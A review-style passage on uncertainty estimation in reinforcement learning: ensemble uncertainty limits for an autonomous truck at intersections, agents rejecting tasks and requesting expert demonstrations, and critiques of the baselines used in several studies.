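Some of the alarms may have been caused by a low mean value rather than by greater disagreement among the members. In this task the agent gets 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision, so the mean value falls as a collision becomes more likely. If the mean falls from 1 to 0.2 while the standard deviation stays at 0.04, the ratio of standard deviation to mean rises from 0.04 to 0.2, although the members disagree no more than before. An alarm triggered this way may be useful for safety, but it doesn't show that the agent lacks knowledge of the situation.

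### Separate limits for risk and ignorance

In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) replace the ratio with two variances. Each of ten ensemble members predicts a return distribution. The epistemic estimate is the variance of the members' means, and the aleatoric estimate is the variance of their averaged distribution. If either is above its limit, the truck stops before the intersection. If it is too late to stop there, the truck follows the network's choice, because standing still in the intersection could cause more collisions.

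One of their scenarios shows why an agent might need a limit on known risk as well. A truck approaches an intersection where obstacles hide the crossing road, and cars are rare. An agent trained to maximise the average return drives through at full speed and collides in 10.8% of episodes, although its predicted return distribution includes the chance of a collision. An agent trained to maximise the average over the worst half of outcomes (CVaR) slows down and collides in 0.1% of episodes, but takes 24.0 seconds instead of 15.8.

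The reckless policy makes sense under the designers' rewards, which are 10 for crossing and −10 for a collision, with a discount factor of 0.95 per second. If we ignore near misses, collisions reduce the average reward from 10 to about 7.8, while the extra 8.2 seconds reduce it to about 6.6, so more knowledge would not make this agent slow down.

In denser traffic, the researchers varied the limits after training. Each of five trained agents drove the same 1,000 test episodes (limits are standard deviations):

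| Agent | Aleatoric limit | Epistemic limit | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | None | None | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Ensemble quantile network | None | None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Ensemble quantile network | 2.0 | None | 0.5% | 38.4 s |
| Ensemble quantile network | 1.5 | None | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Ensemble quantile network | 1.0 | None | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| Ensemble quantile network | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

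The last three rows show two ways to remove the collisions that remain with an aleatoric limit of 1.5. Tightening that limit to 1.0 adds 23.9 seconds per crossing, while keeping it at 1.5 and adding an epistemic limit adds only 1.7 seconds. Over 1,000 crossings, either change avoids about three collisions, but the epistemic limit adds 28 minutes of waiting instead of 6.6 hours. The ensemble's disagreement therefore seems to identify some dangers that the predicted risk misses, although this evidence comes from few collisions.

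Hoel and colleagues ran a separate test in unfamiliar traffic. The truck started close to an intersection with a clear view, and the other cars drove at up to 25 metres per second instead of 15. Collisions increased sharply when there was no limit on epistemic uncertainty. A strict limit kept them close to zero, but more episodes ran out of time because the truck kept waiting.

The safety result means little without the crossing times, because a truck that never moved would also avoid collisions. In familiar traffic, the agent with both limits still crossed in about 49 seconds on average, which suggests that the limits were triggered at least fairly selectively. A stronger test would compare the agent with a truck that stops at random and has the same average delay.

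The size of the priors and the number of networks made little difference to driving in familiar traffic, where even an ensemble with no priors drove reasonably well. But with small priors or too few networks, the agent did not reliably detect the faster cars. Testing only in familiar traffic would therefore not reveal this problem.

### Declining tasks

Zanger and colleagues tested whether agents can decline the right tasks, and included a random baseline. In their gridworld, GoToDoor, an agent must open a door of a given colour. It learns from recordings of a policy that is usually expert but always fails in certain cases, such as when the door is on the north wall. To do better than that policy, the agent must take actions that the data may not cover.

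At the start of each episode, the agent rejects a fixed number of door colours and then gets one of the remaining tasks. All the agents except the random baseline reject the tasks with the highest uncertainty. Their average returns on the smallest and largest grids were:

| How the agent rejects tasks | Smallest grid | Largest grid |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 4.64 |
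| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| Random network distillation | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| Random network distillation with an added prior | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 6.72 |

Agents that used UVU's uncertainty estimates to choose which tasks to reject earned nearly twice the return of agents that rejected tasks at random. Every agent had to reject the same number of tasks, so the improvement did not come from rejecting more of them. This is good evidence that UVU's estimates contain information about which tasks the agent can do.

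Plain random network distillation did worse than chance, so it tended to reject tasks that the agent could have done. Unlike UVU and value ensembles, it does not account for later steps, and most combinations of task and grid look familiar at the start.

The agents only had to rank the tasks, because the researchers fixed the number of rejections. A deployed agent would also have to recognise when every task is too hard, or when it can do all of them. That requires a threshold, which this experiment did not test.

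### Asking for demonstrations

An agent can also ask an expert what to do while it is still learning. The expert's time is limited, so the agent has to decide when a request would help most.

*Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways of measuring uncertainty. One uses a bootstrapped DQN with ten heads. It converts each head's Q-values into action probabilities and uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much these differ between heads. The divergence is about 0.11 if two heads output Q-values of (1, 0) and (0, 1) for two actions, but only about 0.001 if they output (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5). The heads rank the actions differently in both cases, but in the second the choice hardly matters, so the agent has little reason to ask for help.

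The other measure, from NoisyNet, is how much the network's learned noise makes the value of the agent's preferred action vary, expressed as a variance.

Both agents ask when their uncertainty is higher than it was in a set proportion of recent steps. Each request gives up to five consecutive expert actions. The experts were partly trained DQN agents rather than people. Chen and colleagues compared these agents with one that asks at every step until its budget runs out, and with one that asks at random. The table gives the median number of training steps needed to solve each task over 20 runs:

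| Network and way of asking | Cart-Pole | Acrobot | Mountain Car | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped, no requests | 8,000 | 57,000 | 210,000 | 260,000 |
| Bootstrapped, asks early | 8,000 | 45,000 | 170,000 | 310,000 |
| Bootstrapped, asks at random | 7,500 | 31,000 | 100,000 | 217,500 |
| Bootstrapped, asks when uncertain | 7,000 | 25,000 | 85,000 | 205,000 |
| Noisy, no requests | 13,000 | 114,000 | 190,000 | 355,000 |
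| Noisy, asks early | 10,000 | 73,000 | 295,000 | 500,000 |
| Noisy, asks at random | 10,000 | 55,000 | 170,000 | 160,000 |
| Noisy, asks when uncertain | 9,500 | 8,000 | 230,000 | 47,500 |

For the bootstrapped agent, asking when uncertain was always best, but random requests provided most of the benefit. On Mountain Car, random requests saved 110,000 steps, and using uncertainty to decide when to ask saved another 15,000. On the three harder tasks, random requests accounted for roughly 80 to 90% of the total saving. A comparison with an agent that never asks would therefore greatly exaggerate the uncertainty estimate's contribution.

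The noisy network's uncertainty estimate gave less consistent results. It helped a lot on Acrobot and Lunar Lander, but on Mountain Car it did worse than random requests or no requests at all.

*Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) also uses several value heads. The agent averages the variance between heads over all actions and asks the demonstrator for advice when the average exceeds a fixed threshold, about 0.1. In a small gridworld and the Atari game Pong, it did better than agents that asked at random or never asked. It also beat importance advising, which gives advice when the demonstrator's own values differ widely between the best and worst actions and doesn't take into account what the learner already knows.

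Averaging the variance over actions can make an agent ask for help needlessly. Suppose two heads both estimate the value of one action at 10, but their estimates for a second action are −5 and 5. The average variance is 12.5, although both heads rate the first action well above the second. The divergence that Chen and colleagues use would be only about 0.002, so their agent would probably not ask.

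With a fixed threshold, the agent stops asking for help once the heads agree closely enough, but the designer needs to know the scale of the values in advance. A threshold based on recent steps adapts to any scale. However, an agent that asks whenever its uncertainty is in the top 10% of recent values will keep asking on about 10% of steps even after it has mastered the task, unless its uncertainty is still falling or its budget runs out.

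Sahir and Das (2022), in *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce a student agent's requests for advice by having it learn a model of its teacher. The student can then ask only when both it and that model are uncertain. They report that this may improve learning on several Atari games.

### How long to follow the expert

In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) found that how long the help lasts can matter a good deal. Their agent learns to cross intersections in the CARLA driving simulator and asks a rule-based driver for help when either its epistemic or its aleatoric uncertainty is high compared with recent values.

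In fairly dense traffic, an agent given advice for a single step crossed successfully about 67% of the time, the same as an agent with no advice. When the agent followed the expert for five steps and then drove alone for at least five, the success rate rose to 74%. A single corrected action may teach the agent little about a manoeuvre that takes several seconds. When advice was available for 75% of training instead of 50%, the success rate fell to 64%, below that of the agent with no advice.

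This study did not include an agent that asks at random times and then follows the expert for five steps, so the improvement might come from seeing complete manoeuvres rather than from asking at the right moments.

Abouelazm and colleagues also added an emergency stop that makes the trained agent brake when its aleatoric uncertainty is above the 90th percentile of values from a validation set. This raised the success rate of their best agent from about 74% to 76%. For agents trained with a different measure of disagreement, the success rate was 71% with the emergency stop, while one of them had reached 73% without it. Each setting had three training runs, with standard deviations of around five percentage points, so this is weak evidence that the emergency stop helps.

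### Choosing when to use human data

*Offline Robot Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Guided Human Expert Sampling* (Kumar and Kuzovkin, 2022) trains an agent on two datasets, one from a mediocre agent and a smaller one from experts. Training draws on the expert data when ten Q-networks disagree by more than a threshold, and on the mediocre data otherwise. Both datasets are available from the start, and the agent doesn't ask anyone for help while it acts.

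Kumar and Kuzovkin compared this with mixing the same data at random, using CQL as the learning method. Their method learned more than twice as fast on a simulated running robot. When a wheeled robot had to find a monolith using its camera, random mixing needed about five times as many successful human demonstrations to match their method.

This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of uncertainty. The networks usually disagree most early in training, so the method may use more expert data at that stage. It may also use more expert data overall than the 20% in the random mixture. A fairer baseline would use the same amount of expert data at each stage of training, regardless of how much the networks disagree.

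Like the driving studies, these experiments took place only in simulation. Kumar and Kuzovkin say their next step is to test the method on a real robot. Simulated traffic can also be unrealistic in ways that matter here. In the 2021 intersection experiments, the other cars ignored the truck completely, whereas a real driver would usually brake to avoid hitting it.

### When advice is worth having

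An agent can be certain and still choose badly. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an agent that can ask a language model for advice or reuse an earlier answer. One version reuses the old answer whenever asking again seems to have little value and the epistemic variance is low. The paper points out that low variance alone does not limit how much worse that answer may be than the best action. For example, if every head values the old answer at 2 and another action at 9, the variance is zero but following the old answer loses 7.

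High uncertainty does not guarantee that asking will help, either. The same paper notes that an answer gives the agent new information only if the answer is related to the true values of the actions. If a driver and a remote supervisor see the same fog, the supervisor's answer may be no better than a guess. Advice can still be useful if it suggests an action the agent had not considered, especially when there are too many actions to check. But if the agent has already evaluated every action and the adviser knows nothing more, asking only wastes time. The agent therefore needs to estimate how much the adviser knows, and it cannot get that estimate from the disagreement among its own value heads.
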